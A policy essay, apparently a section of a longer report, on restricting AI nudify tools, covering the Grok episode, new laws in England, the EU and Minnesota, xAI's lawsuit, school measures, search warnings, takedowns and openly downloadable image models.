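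The surge in requests to Grok is a reason to take restriction seriously. Nudify sites had existed for years, yet Grok received hundreds of thousands of requests in a few weeks once it offered image editing inside an app people already used. Publicity must have drawn some of those requests. But if convenience can increase demand that much, making these tools harder to reach should reduce it somewhat.

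### Laws on making images and supplying tools

On 6 February 2026, after months of campaigning and soon after the Grok scandal, it became a crime in England and Wales to create a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. It is not an offence if the user reasonably believed the person consented. According to the End Violence Against Women Coalition, the offence might not cover the plain bikini edits that spread on Grok, because it takes its definition of an intimate image from the older law on sharing such images. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, makes it a crime to supply nudify tools.

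Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited nudify apps and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban is days old, so its effect can't be measured yet. Enforcing it against the operators will be hard. ISD identified 14 companies behind nudify sites, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles, and found none registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules. Regulators may have more success with the app stores, search engines and hosting companies that the operators rely on.

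In May 2026, Minnesota's legislators voted 197 to 1 to pass the first US law banning websites, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part the original photo did not. The law took effect on 1 August, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

xAI sued five days before that, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The US Justice Department backed the company, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, largely because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which he took as a sign that it did not really fear irreparable harm. The judge added that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, according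 to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports.

xAI says that Grok's image tool already has "rigorous protections" against such images, and it has begun suing users who it says evade them. One might wonder why a company with working safeguards would fight a ban. Part of the answer may be the size of the penalty. If each of the 1,469 cases in the sample by Fontana and colleagues were a violation, the fines would come to about $735 million. Many of them would fall outside Minnesota or outside the definition, but a supplier whose safeguards fail 3% of the time has a lot to fear from a fine for each failure.

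The law might also work because of that same fear. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. The change took about five weeks at most, and no criminal law against individual offenders has shown an effect that quickly.

### Does a badly drafted ban build norms?

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, has no sympathy for nudify tools and thinks people should shun those who use them. But Masnick (2026) argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that norms take time to form, and that an unconstitutional law does nothing to help them form. In his view, Minnesota's ban just lets Elon Musk, who owns xAI, pose as a martyr for free speech.

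Masnick contrasts Minnesota's new ban with the state's older law against sharing private sexual images, which its supreme court upheld in 2020. The older law covers only images that someone shares intentionally and without consent, and it exempts journalism, medical treatment and research, among other things. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports xAI's complaint that the new ban is so broad it would cover pictures of shirtless men and swimwear.

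The usual reply is that a law at least marks the conduct as wrong. According to the End Violence Against Women Coalition, Clare McGlynn said the English offence "sends a clear message" and provides a foundation for further action. This doesn't really answer Masnick, because the English offence depends on consent, which is the kind of limit he wants. No survey seems to have asked people in Minnesota what they think of nudify tools before and after the law, so both sides are guessing about its effect on norms.

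A better reply is that a ban on suppliers can work without changing anybody's mind, as long as the tool stops producing the images. A ban on lead paint likewise works even on people who have never heard of it. But this makes careful drafting more important, because a ban has no effect while a court has suspended it.

A ban on the tools is difficult to draft. An offence aimed at users can depend on consent because a user usually knows whether the woman in the photo agreed, but the company running the tool can't tell. If a ban applied only to images made without consent, the company would have to verify consent or refuse everyone, and Minnesota's legislators may have thought it simpler to require refusal. Defining nudity is just as difficult. A narrow definition is easier to defend in court, but more than half of the confirmed Grok cases involved a change into a sexualised outfit, and some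 of those images would be legal under a ban that covered only nudity.

### Lessons, school rules and age limits

Passing a fake nude round a class is a form of cyberbullying, so the small average benefit of cyberbullying courses probably extends to it, though no trial seems to have tested this. The course content would have to change, since pupils may not think a fake counts. In ISD's research, one forum user argued that a nude can't be illegal if the "naked version" doesn't exist, and lessons would need to rebut that argument.

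Lessons that correct pupils' beliefs about their peers look promising against AI-made sexual images. If about 2% of young people have made a deepfake nude, a teacher can truthfully say that very few do it. The risk is that curious pupils will learn about tools they hadn't heard of. A trial could measure this by asking pupils some months later whether they had tried one, and comparing those who had the lesson with those who didn't.

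Bystander training can help only once someone shows the fake to others. It has had little detectable effect online, and leniency towards viewers may make it less likely to work.

School discipline transfers better to AI-made images. A headteacher can order a boy to stay away from the girl whose picture he faked. Extra staff in the corridors won't stop him making the image in his bedroom, so rules covering off-campus behaviour matter at least as much as they do for real pictures.

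Keeping girls off social media would do little to protect them, because a classmate can photograph them or take a picture from the school's website. Age checks on nudify sites would be more useful against teenage offenders. Of the 163 sites that ISD could open from the United Kingdom, only two checked that users were over 18. But teenagers would find ways round the checks, as Australian children did with social media. Ordering a nudify site to check ages would also imply that adults may use it.

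### Criminal law and warnings

Someone who shares an intimate image without consent in England and Wales runs little risk of conviction. Someone who makes a fake and keeps it must run almost none, because the police usually learn of a case from the victim, and she doesn't know the fake exists. The creation offence is more useful once a fake has surfaced, because prosecutors can then charge the boy who made it even if a friend shared it. They can also charge anyone who asked for it.

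People who pay for an image are more likely to be caught, as happened when South Korean police arrested one seller's customers. A nudify site with a million customers would have far more records, and if police could get them, even a few cases might make offenders start to worry about being traced.

Warnings could reach people who search for a tool. In the experiment with a fake upload site, warnings cut the share of men who continued by about a third. If warnings on search results were as effective, they would have prevented about 13 million of the 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites, or 8%. Even that is optimistic, because the men in the experiment had clicked on an advert, and people who search for a nudify tool may be more determined. But newcomers probably rely on search more than regular users do, so a warning might discourage a larger share of them from starting.

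The new laws make these warnings easier to write. Since February, a search engine has been able to show users in England a simple, accurate warning that creating the image is a crime.

### Takedowns and closures

Removal rules and hash matching apply to AI-made sexual images almost unchanged. Victims may even find it easier to prove their case to a moderator, because they can often produce the ordinary photo that someone altered.

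Hash matching is weaker against AI-made images because an abuser can keep making new ones. A vengeful ex-boyfriend has a limited number of real pictures, and once platforms have hashes of them all, he has no new ones to post. With a nudify tool, he can make another in a minute, and its hash won't match the old ones. Refusing to generate the image helps the victim more than deleting it afterwards, and only the companies that run the tools can refuse.

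Closing nudify sites will push some of the abuse elsewhere, as closing a deepfake forum may have done. The operators make their money from customers, so they will try to reopen. But much of the promotion is paid for, and it can dwindle when the payments stop. On the Reddit forums that *It Takes a Forum* covers, mentions of the most promoted service fell sharply in October 2025, when it changed its terms so that it could cancel promoters' rewards, though some users moved to rival services.

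### Models that anyone can run

Every form of restriction so far depends on a company that can refuse. Some developers publish image models for anyone to download, and a person with a suitable computer can run one at home, where no company sees the request or takes a payment. The user can also remove the safeguards, and a later ban wouldn't delete copies already downloaded. According to ISD, researchers have found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable models customised to reproduce the likeness of particular real people.

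In May 2025 one of the largest hosts of such models stopped carrying those that depict real people. *It Takes a Forum* found that mentions of models and related files on an anonymous forum rose briefly in July and August, and suggests this may be displacement. Its data start in June, after the ban, so these mentions can't be compared with the level before it. Some members complained that they could no longer find what they wanted, and others shared copies privately. The ban inconvenienced members, but a determined user could get round it.

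How much this undermines restriction depends on how many people can use such models without help, and the same study is more encouraging on that point. Forum members made 17,702 requests for a generated image, and only 62 (0.4%) drew a reply with one. The true rate is probably higher, because the software that sorted the posts could miss replies and people may have delivered images elsewhere. Even so, most people who asked seem to have received no image. Of 71 named users who started posting their own images, 40 had previously exchanged messages with members who taught the technique. This suggests that the skill is still a barrier, though it doesn't prove that the teaching made the difference, since keen beginners would seek out teachers anyway.

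A 14-year-old who would use an app to embarrass a classmate is unlikely to get over that barrier. If the apps and websites became hard to find, he might well give up, while the forum's experienced members would carry on as before. The barrier will probably fall as the software gets easier to use, so any reduction may last for years but not permanently. Governments could check whether restriction is working by asking a large sample of pupils the same questions every year, because if it is, cases in schools should fall well before activity on the forums does.
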